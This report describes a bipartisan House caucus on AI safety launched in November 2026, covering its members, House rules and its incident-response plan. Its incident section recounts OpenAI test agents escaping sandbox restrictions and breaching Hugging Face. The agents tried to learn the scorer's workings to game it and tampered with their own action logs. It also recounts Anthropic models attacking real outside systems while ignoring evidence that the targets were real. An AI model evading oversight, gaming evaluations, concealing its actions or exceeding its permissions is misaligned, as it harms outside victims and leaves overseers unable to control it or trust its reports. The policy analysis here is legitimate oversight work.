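# The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched in November 2026

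## The launch and what a congressional caucus is

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a voluntary group of members of the United States House of Representatives who want federal safeguards against the most serious risks of artificial intelligence. Its three co-chairs launched it on 19 November 2026: George Whitesides (Democrat, California), Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia). Another 26 lawmakers joined as founding members. Such a caucus has no power to pass, amend or block a bill.

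In their launch statement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Whitesides, 2026), the co-chairs warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems and threats to national security. They cited recent security incidents, including one in July, when an experimental OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, so it can act on computers and networks, while a simple chatbot only returns text. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each bill sets its own legal threshold for what counts as a frontier model.

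Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In July, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who is also a founding member, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It is harder for Congress to require a test of how likely loss of control is, because the term is among several in the debate that still lack agreed evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the think tank's critique of one proposed federal framework, treats this gap as a basic weakness.

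The co-chairs described the caucus in somewhat different tones. Whitesides complained that people in Washington too often frame the debate as "a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether", and presented the caucus as a middle course. Moran said much the same about innovation and safety ("We can, and we should, do both") and added that AI should not be a partisan issue. Moran mentioned no particular danger, while Beyer cited cyberattacks involving AI agents and growing warnings from leaders and researchers inside the companies that build the technology. "We can't afford to wait for a major catastrophe," Beyer said. Whitesides and Moran both described the rules they want as "smart, targeted", which suggests narrow ones, but none of the three co-chairs named a bill.

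The founders also put out a one-page summary with more on cyberattacks. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, quoted its central argument that AI tools can now find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them, so attackers need far less technical skill than before. The founders saw acute risks to critical infrastructure, personal data and the financial sector. They also made a political argument, citing midterm polling that, according to Smalley, found that more than half of American voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. The second figure is probably more useful to a group with members from both parties.

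The co-chairs set the caucus five tasks:

- Champion AI safety legislation, both by developing new proposals and by endorsing existing bills with support from both parties.
- Respond rapidly to AI incidents: call in developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff, then look for possible policy responses.
- Equip congressional offices with information on AI developments, contacts among outside experts and help with complicated policy decisions.
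- Raise public awareness through statements, op-eds and press events, so that AI safety becomes a national priority.
- Shape Congress's AI agenda, partly by giving a say to members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI bills.

Whitesides seems to care most about legislation. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Whitesides, in an interview with Politico, described the caucus as a "conduit" for sound bills, which its members would help improve and bring to a vote of the full House. Whitesides said most other groups in the House concentrate on educating members or on writing legislation within their own party. Legislation is also the task for which a caucus has the weakest formal means, because of how the House divides its work.

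### The House, its committees and its parties

Congress, which makes federal law, consists of the House and the Senate. Voters in each of 435 districts elect one House member every two years. The Senate has 100 members, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. Both chambers must pass a bill in identical form before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Each two-year House term corresponds to one numbered "Congress". The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, and the 120th begins immediately afterward.

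Most of the work on a bill takes place in standing committees, which are permanent panels with fixed subjects. House or Senate rules send each bill to the committee that handles its subject, known as the committee of jurisdiction. Its members can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills go no further because the committee doesn't act on them. AI fits this system poorly because it touches commerce, science, national security and the courts, which fall under different committees.

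The party with the most seats in the House supplies the Speaker, who presides over the chamber, and the chair of every standing committee. Its leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. Republicans have held both chambers during the 119th Congress. Democrats will take the majority in both in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

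The word "caucus" has two meanings in Congress. It can mean all the members of one party in a chamber, such as the House Democratic Caucus, which chooses the party's leaders. It can also mean a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, such as the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. To avoid confusion, Eckman (2023) calls the second kind "informal Member organizations" in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

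Members like such groups because they are easy to start. Eckman writes that members can form one without passing a law or changing a House or party rule, and can join as many as they like. They often form them to address subjects that several committees share. Whitesides, Moran and Beyer needed only each other and some willing colleagues to start theirs. A committee is much harder to create. Newsweek reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants one for AI safety with members from both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Congress as a whole would have to agree to it.

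### What a caucus may do under House rules

A caucus like this one is officially a Congressional Member Organization, which members form "to pursue common legislative objectives", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*. The committee oversees the running of the House and keeps the register of caucuses. To register, the organizers send it a letter on official letterhead with the group's name, a statement of purpose, the names of its officers and the contact details of the staff who will work on its issues. The committee then approves the request and adds the group to a public list. Senators may join, but at least one officer must be a member of the House.

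Like-minded members can meet without doing any of this, but Eckman explains that they have to register if they want to have their office staff work for the group, or to mention it in official communications or on their official House websites. The co-chairs announced the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on Whitesides's House website, so they have to register it.

Caucuses are easy to form, and there are many of them. Eckman counted 408 registered caucuses in 2021–2022, against 105 twenty years earlier. The Committee on House Administration's February list, *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), includes a Bicycle Caucus, a Compost Caucus and a Congressional Algae Caucus. Some observers whom Eckman cites think that caucuses have become too numerous to mean much, since nearly every cause now has one. Others object that they compete with the committees and give special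 interests undue attention. Joining a caucus requires almost nothing of members, and they can belong to as many as they like, so a member's name on the list of an AI safety caucus is rather weak evidence of commitment.

Staff are a caucus's tightest constraint because it cannot employ anyone. Aides in members' offices, usually those of the chairs, do its work as part of their regular duties. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023) limits each member to 18 permanent employees plus four others, such as interns and part-timers. These employees also handle the office's other work, from farm policy to lost passports. On the February list, one aide to Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, is the contact for at least four caucuses, including ones on disabilities and substance use.

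AI specialists are scarcer still. As of October, no House member's personal staff appeared to include anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*). Moran was about to hire the first, a fellow for the 120th Congress. In other offices, Moran told Irwin, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". If the hire goes ahead, the caucus will have access to one full-time AI staffer, paid by and answerable to Moran, one of its co-chairs.

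Money is simpler, because there is hardly any. The rules as Eckman set them out in 2023 come to this:

| Subject | A caucus or its members may | They may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Have aides in members' offices help with the caucus's legislative aims | Hire anyone in the caucus's name |
| Money | Spend members' personal funds on it | Support it directly, as a separate body, from members' official office allowances |
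| Outside help | Invite outside speakers to address members | Accept funds, goods or services from private individuals or organizations to support it |
| Premises and mail | Ask for internal House mail, an intranet page and a postbox | Have office space, or send mail free of postage |
| Publications | Use a section of a member's official website, and prepare material on its issues | Run a separate website, or print stationery at public expense |

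The ban on outside support matters because AI companies and the groups that campaign for and against regulation have a great deal of money. They can send people to brief the caucus, but they cannot pay for its staff or supplies. The rule on websites explains why the caucus's founding statement appears among the press releases of only one of its three chairs.

Caucuses once had far more resources. Before 1995 the House recognized "legislative service organizations", which could pool public money from members' allowances, hire staff and occupy House offices. The largest, the Democratic Study Group, had 18 full-time employees and a budget of $1.6 million in 1993. Critics argued that the arrangement let members escape House spending and ethics rules, since some groups took money from lobbyists and one from foreign governments. Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections and abolished all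 28 organizations the following January, under the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich. Some scholars whom Eckman cites suspect that saving money was not the only motive, because independent groups with their own experts stood in the way of a Speaker who wanted tighter central control. Caucuses can no longer hire their own staff, so an AI safety caucus in 2026 has to borrow engineers.

Since 2015, the House has allowed a partial exception for large, established caucuses that qualify as "eligible". Members of these caucuses may transfer part of their allowances to an account that pays for shared staff. Eleven groups had this status in 2021–2022. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations’ Handbook* (2023), even eligible groups have no statutory, legislative or oversight authority.

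### Six weeks before the end of a Congress

A caucus's registration lasts for one Congress. The co-chairs launched this one 45 days before the 119th Congress ends, so they will have to register it again in January to keep its standing. Bills that have not become law by the end of a Congress also lapse and must be reintroduced. With Thanksgiving and Christmas still to come, the caucus could do very little of its first task, legislation, in the time left.

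So the launch makes more sense as preparation for the 120th Congress. Moran's new fellow is also for that Congress. By starting in November, the founders could gather members from both parties before the majority changed hands and have a group ready for the opening weeks, when members introduce many of their bills. The co-chairs' positions also change in January, when Whitesides and Beyer move into the majority and Moran moves out of it.

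A caucus can become "eligible" and share paid staff only if it was registered in the preceding Congress and enough members paid for staff they shared with it during that Congress. The House rules of 2023 set the threshold at 30 members, up from 15 in the previous two Congresses, when Democrats last ran the House. The new caucus launched with 29 members, six weeks before the 119th Congress ended, so it could hardly qualify for the 120th under either threshold. The earliest realistic date is January 2029, assuming the House keeps the category at all. Until then, the caucus will depend on staff time from members' offices.

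### Whether it is the first

The co-chairs say theirs is the first congressional caucus "focused specifically on addressing AI safety and security risks" from increasingly advanced systems, while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Newsweek repeated the claim almost word for word. The claim to be first depends mostly on the word "specifically".

An earlier AI caucus, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, was already on the February register, with four co-chairs: Beyer, California Democrat Doris Matsui, and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Michael McCaul of Texas. The earlier caucus says on its website that it aims to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social impacts of AI, and to ensure that Americans benefit from rapid innovation. It brings together experts from universities, government and companies to discuss new technologies. Beyer now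 co-chairs both groups.

The two caucuses differ in their stated purpose, though perhaps less in practice. The older caucus's mission is almost entirely to keep offices informed and connect them with experts, which is one of the new caucus's five tasks. The new caucus also has a narrower subject, promises to respond to incidents and, most importantly, intends to endorse bills. House rules would have allowed the older caucus to take on any of this if its co-chairs had agreed.

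The founders were also not the first bipartisan group in the House to press for AI safety standards. The Problem Solvers Caucus, which has members from both parties, already had a working group on AI. On 24 September 2026 its co-chairs, Fitzpatrick and the New York Democrat Tom Suozzi, joined that working group in a letter to President Trump, who was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. They asked for US leadership on international standards for safe and secure AI, and for coordination with China that would include testing and incident reporting, according to the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026). They also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. These requests overlap heavily with what Whitesides, Moran and Beyer announced eight weeks later, but they came from one working group inside a general-purpose caucus.

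The new caucus is probably the first specifically for AI safety, though this would be hard to prove. The Committee on House Administration publishes lists of registered caucuses only back to 2001, the Senate has no register, and neither chamber tracks the hundreds of groups that never sign up. Of the older AI caucus's four co-chairs, all but McCaul joined the new one at its launch, Beyer as a co-chair and Obernolte and Matsui as founding members.

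## The members of the caucus

The caucus had 29 members at its launch: 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Early press reports gave smaller numbers. Smalley wrote that seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans, which is correct but leaves out the three co-chairs, one of them a Republican. Wheatley described a "26-member caucus" with seven Republicans, which is wrong. In the launch statement, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides names the co-chairs first and then lists 26 other people as founding members, so the sum is:

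| | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Founding members | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| All members at launch | 21 | 8 | 29 |

The eight Republicans are Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Ben Cline of Virginia, Mike Flood of Nebraska, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, Jay Obernolte of California, and Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore, all of Utah.

More members may have joined since the launch. Newsweek mentioned no new ones when it covered the caucus in December. In its official register, the Committee on House Administration lists only each caucus's officers and leaves the full membership list to the caucus. The launch statement is therefore still the best record of who belongs.

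### States and committees

The table below lists each member's party, state and committee seats most relevant to AI. The seats come from the Clerk of the House's *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States*, compiled in September 2025. Beyer and Moore had no seats directly relevant to AI, so the table lists their seats on Ways and Means, the tax committee. "China" stands for the select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

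| Member | Party | State | Committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Whitesides (co-chair) | D | California | Science; Armed Services |
| Nathaniel Moran (co-chair) | R | Texas | China |
| Don Beyer (co-chair) | D | Virginia | Ways and Means |
| Ben Cline | R | Virginia | Intelligence; Judiciary; Appropriations |
| Mike Flood | R | Nebraska | Financial Services |
| Pat Harrigan | R | North Carolina | Science; Armed Services |
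| Mike Kennedy | R | Utah | Science |
| Celeste Maloy | R | Utah | Appropriations |
| Blake Moore | R | Utah | Ways and Means |
| Jay Obernolte | R | California | Energy and Commerce; Science |
| Yassamin Ansari | D | Arizona | Oversight |
| Greg Casar | D | Texas | Oversight |
| Yvette Clarke | D | New York | Energy and Commerce |
| Bill Foster | D | Illinois | Science; Financial Services |
| Valerie Foushee | D | North Carolina | Science |
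| Josh Gottheimer | D | New Jersey | Intelligence; Financial Services |
| Jim Himes | D | Connecticut | Intelligence; Financial Services |
| Sara Jacobs | D | California | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs |
| Ro Khanna | D | California | Armed Services; Oversight; China |
| Sam Liccardo | D | California | Financial Services |
| Ted Lieu | D | California | Judiciary; Foreign Affairs |
| Zoe Lofgren | D | California | Science; Judiciary |
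| Doris Matsui | D | California | Energy and Commerce |
| April McClain Delaney | D | Maryland | Science |
| Scott Peters | D | California | Energy and Commerce |
| Brad Sherman | D | California | Financial Services; Foreign Affairs |
| Suhas Subramanyam | D | Virginia | Science; Oversight |
| Ritchie Torres | D | New York | Financial Services; China |
| Lori Trahan | D | Massachusetts | Energy and Commerce |

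Ten of the 29 members are from California, nine Democrats and one Republican, Obernolte. Khanna, Liccardo and Lofgren represent parts of Silicon Valley, so some of their constituents work for the companies that the caucus wants to regulate. That gives these members easy access to a lot of expertise, and perhaps also a reason to be careful. Utah has only four House members, and three of them joined, all Republicans.

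The caucus is best represented on the Science Committee, which handles federal research and the government's AI standards office. Nine of the 39 members on the Clerk's list for that committee belong to the caucus, including a third of the committee's Democrats. On Energy and Commerce, which writes many of the rules for business, five of the 54 members belong. Obernolte is the only Republican among those five and the only caucus member who sits on both committees. If a safety bill has to pass through Energy and Commerce, it will need support from many members outside the caucus.

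Cline, Gottheimer and Himes sit on the Intelligence Committee, where members can see classified material on foreign cyberattacks. Seven members, including Himes and Gottheimer, sit on the Financial Services Committee. Their membership is somewhat unexpected because that committee seldom features in debates about loss of control of AI, but the founders named the financial sector as a likely target of AI-enabled attacks.

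The other 13 members, including Moran and Beyer, had no seat on Energy and Commerce, Science or Intelligence. This affects what they learn as well as what they can vote on. Irwin explains that technical knowledge of AI in Congress usually comes from committee staff, who brief the members of their committee, and that each member's own aides then interpret the briefings. Moran's China committee has staff who specialize in technology, but it has no authority to amend a bill or send one to the floor. The co-chairs offer a voice to members outside the committees of jurisdiction, a group that includes the co-chairs themselves.

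No caucus member chaired a standing committee when the Clerk compiled the list. Both parties will reassign committee seats in January. Democrats will get the larger share and, as the majority party, will hire most of the committee staff.

### The Republican share

Republicans make up 28% of the caucus. They held half the seats in the House when the caucus launched, and they will hold about 40% in January. Roughly one in ten House Democrats joined at the launch, compared with one in 27 House Republicans. The caucus has 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, and it would need six more Republicans to match the party balance of the new House.

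The caucus is still bipartisan, and Smalley and Wheatley both found it noteworthy that even seven Republicans joined, given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. But the imbalance looks larger next to the House's previous joint effort on AI. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up an AI task force with 12 members from each party. Leaders picked those members and could guarantee an even split, whereas joining a caucus is voluntary.

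Eight of the 29 members served on the task force, going by the list FedScoop published: Republicans Obernolte and Cline, and Democrats Beyer, Clarke, Foster, Foushee, Jacobs and Lieu. Half of the task force's Democrats joined the caucus, but only two of its 12 Republicans did.

The ten missing Republicans are obvious candidates to recruit, but only seven will still be in the House after January. Michelle Steel has already left, and Darrell Issa and Neal Dunn retire that month. The remaining seven include French Hill, who chairs Financial Services in the 119th Congress, and Kat Cammack and Laurel Lee, who both sit on Energy and Commerce, where the caucus has just one Republican. If most of the seven have not joined by the end of 2027, that would suggest the caucus is struggling to attract even the Republicans who know the subject best.

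The Democrats are more numerous, but they don't all agree. According to Fadel (2026), in *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, Casar wants to pause advanced AI development temporarily. This goes much further than the "targeted" rules the co-chairs describe.

### What the co-chairs had done on AI

Beyer has the longest record of the three. When the task force began its work, FedScoop called Beyer one of the House's top voices on AI and mentioned that the congressman was also a graduate student in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems. Augusta Free Press' *Rep. Don Beyer to serve on bipartisan task force on artificial intelligence* lists several other roles that Beyer held at the time:

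- vice chair of the older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus
- vice chair of the AI working group of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats
- member of an earlier bipartisan working group on AI under Kevin McCarthy, Johnson's predecessor as Speaker
- author of one AI bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, and among the main backers of another, the CREATE AI Act

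The task force finished in December 2024 with a 273-page report that made more than 80 recommendations and endorsed over a dozen bills. In May 2025, Beyer said this work had given lawmakers "a great running start" on guardrails (Nextgov, *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, 2025). The tone was more urgent by September 2026, when Beyer and Trahan led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI "immediately" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

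Moran, who has represented an East Texas district since 2023, started with less background in AI and has focused on writing bills. Irwin calls Moran "arguably the most proactive Republican House member on AI safety and transparency." On 25 June 2026, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department. KTBB's *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill* quotes Moran as saying, "AI is a powerful engine of innovation, and I want to see it flourish ..." About a month later, OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, and Irwin thinks no other bill before Congress would have forced the company to disclose it. The AI Kill Switch Act followed in July. Moran has also cosponsored three bills on export controls.

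Moran's standing with other Republicans is harder to judge. President Trump endorsed Moran, and lobbyists told Irwin that the congressman was quietly nudging the party toward a firmer position on AI safety. Moran rejects that description, saying lawmakers make up their own minds. One would expect a Republican in this position to say that whether or not the lobbyists are right, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Policy advocates expect more AI bills from Moran next year.

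The co-chairs had begun to converge about a month before the launch. This autumn at The Curve, an AI conference, Democrats Beyer and Jacobs floated a bill that combines parts of two bills by Moran, a Republican. Moran told Irwin in October that he was "in the process of looking at" it.

Whitesides, the newcomer among the co-chairs, is a former chief executive of Virgin Galactic, a spaceflight company, and entered the House in January 2025, too late to serve on the task force. The February register of caucuses lists Whitesides as a co-chair of a caucus on space exploration, but not of the one on AI. Whitesides appears to have a shorter record on AI than Beyer and Moran, but is the only co-chair on the Science Committee and seems to have taken on much of the public work of the launch.

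Obernolte holds no office in the new caucus but may matter as much as the people who do. He is a computer engineer and video game developer by trade, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*, and he chaired the task force, with Lieu as co-chair. On the day Moran introduced the incident reporting bill, the Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the federal AI standards office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Most bills don't get as far as committee approval. If this one is enacted, the office will no longer depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the executive branch.

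### Who returns in January

All 29 members, including the eight Republicans, will sit in the 120th Congress. Keeping all eight is unusual in a year when about a third of House Republicans are leaving through retirement or defeat. The timing of the announcement probably explains this. The co-chairs released the list 16 days after the 3 November election, when they knew who was coming back and had little reason to sign up colleagues with six weeks left in office.

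New maps have moved several members to different districts. Casar moved from the 35th district to the 37th after Texas redrew its map to favor Republicans. In Utah, a court-ordered map turned Moore's 1st district into a safe Democratic seat. Moore won the 2nd, which had been Maloy's, while Maloy moved to the 3rd and Kennedy to the 4th. Burgess Owens, the only Utah representative outside the caucus, is retiring, so from January all three of the state's House Republicans will belong to it.

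Other bipartisan groups with an interest in AI fared worse. Brian Fitzpatrick, the Republican co-chair of the Problem Solvers Caucus, lost to a Democrat. McCaul, the only co-chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus who did not join the new group, is retiring. Unless the older caucus recruits a co-chair from outside the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, members of the new caucus will run both.

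## How the caucus would respond to AI incidents and inform offices

Recent events shaped the caucus's rapid response task more than its other four. In the launch statement, Representative George Whitesides and the other co-chairs cited four incidents: OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, and three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. All four happened during tests of how well the models could hack. Companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, and they switch off some of its usual safeguards to see its full capabilities.

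### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Their task was to solve a set of hacking problems, some of which may have no solution, without using the internet or communicating with agents working on other problems. They got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and started looking for help on other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release.

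The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. From 13 July they attacked OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

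Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI investigated only after an internal alert on 19 July, and two days later it announced that its own models were responsible.

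The company had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents' activity then caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume.

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests like these. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It thinks its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had an earlier version of this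 monitoring in July but had not applied it to these tests.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

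| Model | Who was affected | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the test's fictional target | The model took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems, one of them at a security company | Harmful software ran on all 15; the model used the security company's credentials to enter its database |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company | The model broke into an application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
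| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (found in August) | Outside organizations | The model broke into their systems after failing to abort its task |

The fourth incident was also the oldest, from January 2026. The earliest of the other three dated to April.

The co-chairs wrote that Anthropic's models had "escaped testing environments", and Smalley reported that they "broke out". According to Anthropic, the models did not have to break out, because a setup error in an outside contractor's test environment had left the internet connection open, even though the company had told the models they had no access. The difference hardly matters to the companies the models attacked, but it matters to lawmakers because a rule against leaving connections open would have helped in Anthropic's case and done little in OpenAI's.

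Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it partly withdrew this account, saying that the models had explained away considerable evidence that their targets were real and had kept going even when they might do harm. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that it was on the real internet, its behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

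Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its hacking tests and built a tool that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a human. Anthropic also asked outside testers to seal their test systems, tell the model exactly what is off limits and monitor each run live. According to the same post, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

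### Running the July breach through the plan

The co-chairs plan for the caucus to respond "when significant AI safety incidents or developments occur", first with a briefing and then with a policy response. They have not defined "significant", named anyone to make that judgment or set a deadline for the briefing. An informal group can probably manage without such rules, but nobody will be able to tell whether a response was late.

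Had the caucus existed in July, it could have learned roughly this:

| Date | What became public | What the caucus could have learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent | Hugging Face could have described the attack and how it contained it, but not who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible | OpenAI could have explained which models it was testing and which safeguards it had switched off |
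| 28–29 July | OpenAI disclosed the use of accounts on four other services; Hugging Face published a technical account | Both companies could have given a better idea of the scale |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published full reports | OpenAI could have explained the missed warnings, and the researchers how the agents had worked together |

The most useful early witness would have been Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to it. Government officials would have had less to offer. According to a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation. That suggests the White House was relying on the company's account like everyone else. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat,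 was still asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

An early briefing would also have got the motive partly wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. The two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Forlini reports that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their solutions pass as legitimate. They had also tampered with records of their own actions. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were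 trying to defeat.

A member who attended one briefing in late July would therefore have heard only about cheating on an exam. By the end of August, the story also included concealment and a company that had overlooked warnings for weeks. A second briefing in September would probably have been more useful than the first, but the plan does not provide for one.

The last step, finding a policy response, happened quickly without a caucus. Lieu and Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's announcement and about a month before the full reports. Their main remedy, a reliable way to shut a system down, fits the first account of the breach better than the later one. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, once it noticed something was wrong. Its bigger problem was that the agents had been misbehaving since May and nobody had grasped how serious it was. The bill also provides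 for outside auditors and need not be rejected over this mismatch, but the episode shows the risk of choosing a remedy in the first week.

### What the caucus could not have found out

A caucus can invite a company to a briefing, but unlike a committee, it cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Lawmakers' attempts to question OpenAI and Anthropic last summer show roughly how much voluntary requests achieve.

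On 31 July the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Republican Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Democrat Delia Ramirez of Illinois, asked OpenAI for a briefing, without setting a deadline. In their letter, they said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wants to pause advanced AI development, went further. On 10 August he and 28 other House members sent OpenAI more than 23 questions and asked it to release its logs, the detailed records of what the agents had done. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026) lists the signers. All 29 were Democrats, and nine, including Whitesides, later joined the caucus. Casar and 21 colleagues sent a similar letter to Anthropic, according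 to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026).

Both companies replied within three weeks, and neither released its logs. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) called its response "insufficient" and listed questions it had left open:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without authorization
- how it had classified the models' risk before the test began
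- whether it had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency
- what had become of the credentials and data that the models took

In a similar letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits over the past year, or confirmed that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. There had been others. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full, but had no way to penalize them if they didn't.

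Companies might respond more warmly to the caucus. A private invitation from members of both parties is less hostile than a public list of accusations from one party, and a company that wants a federal law has reason to stay on good terms with those members. But the company would still decide what information to share, and if it faces lawsuits or an official investigation, its lawyers will also tell it to say as little as possible.

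Members also cannot call official hearings on their own. On 10 August, Casar and 18 other members had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, as Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) records. A month later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, could open an investigation himself. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for a wide range of documents and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the answers are unsatisfactory, a committee can use its legal powers, whereas a caucus can only write another letter or try to interest a committee.

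The plan also depends on someone noticing the incident and disclosing it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that its model had attacked outside systems in January. It began searching only in response to OpenAI's disclosure in July, and might have taken longer without it. Moran's incident reporting bill would require companies to notify the government, but until something like it becomes law, the caucus will usually hear about an incident only if the company or a victim chooses to disclose it.

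### Outside experts and the advice Congress already has

Between incidents, the caucus plans to keep offices informed and connect them with outside experts. Smalley reported that it will pursue such relationships "aggressively". Since the caucus cannot hire anyone or accept free services, its help will probably consist of a good list of contacts and an aide who takes offices' calls. An office with no AI specialist would still get some benefit from knowing whom to call about a bill or an incident.

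Congress already has plenty of general advice. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for any member who asks, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programs and assesses new technologies. Congress also had a specialist body for assessing technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995, the same year the House abolished the old, better-staffed caucuses.

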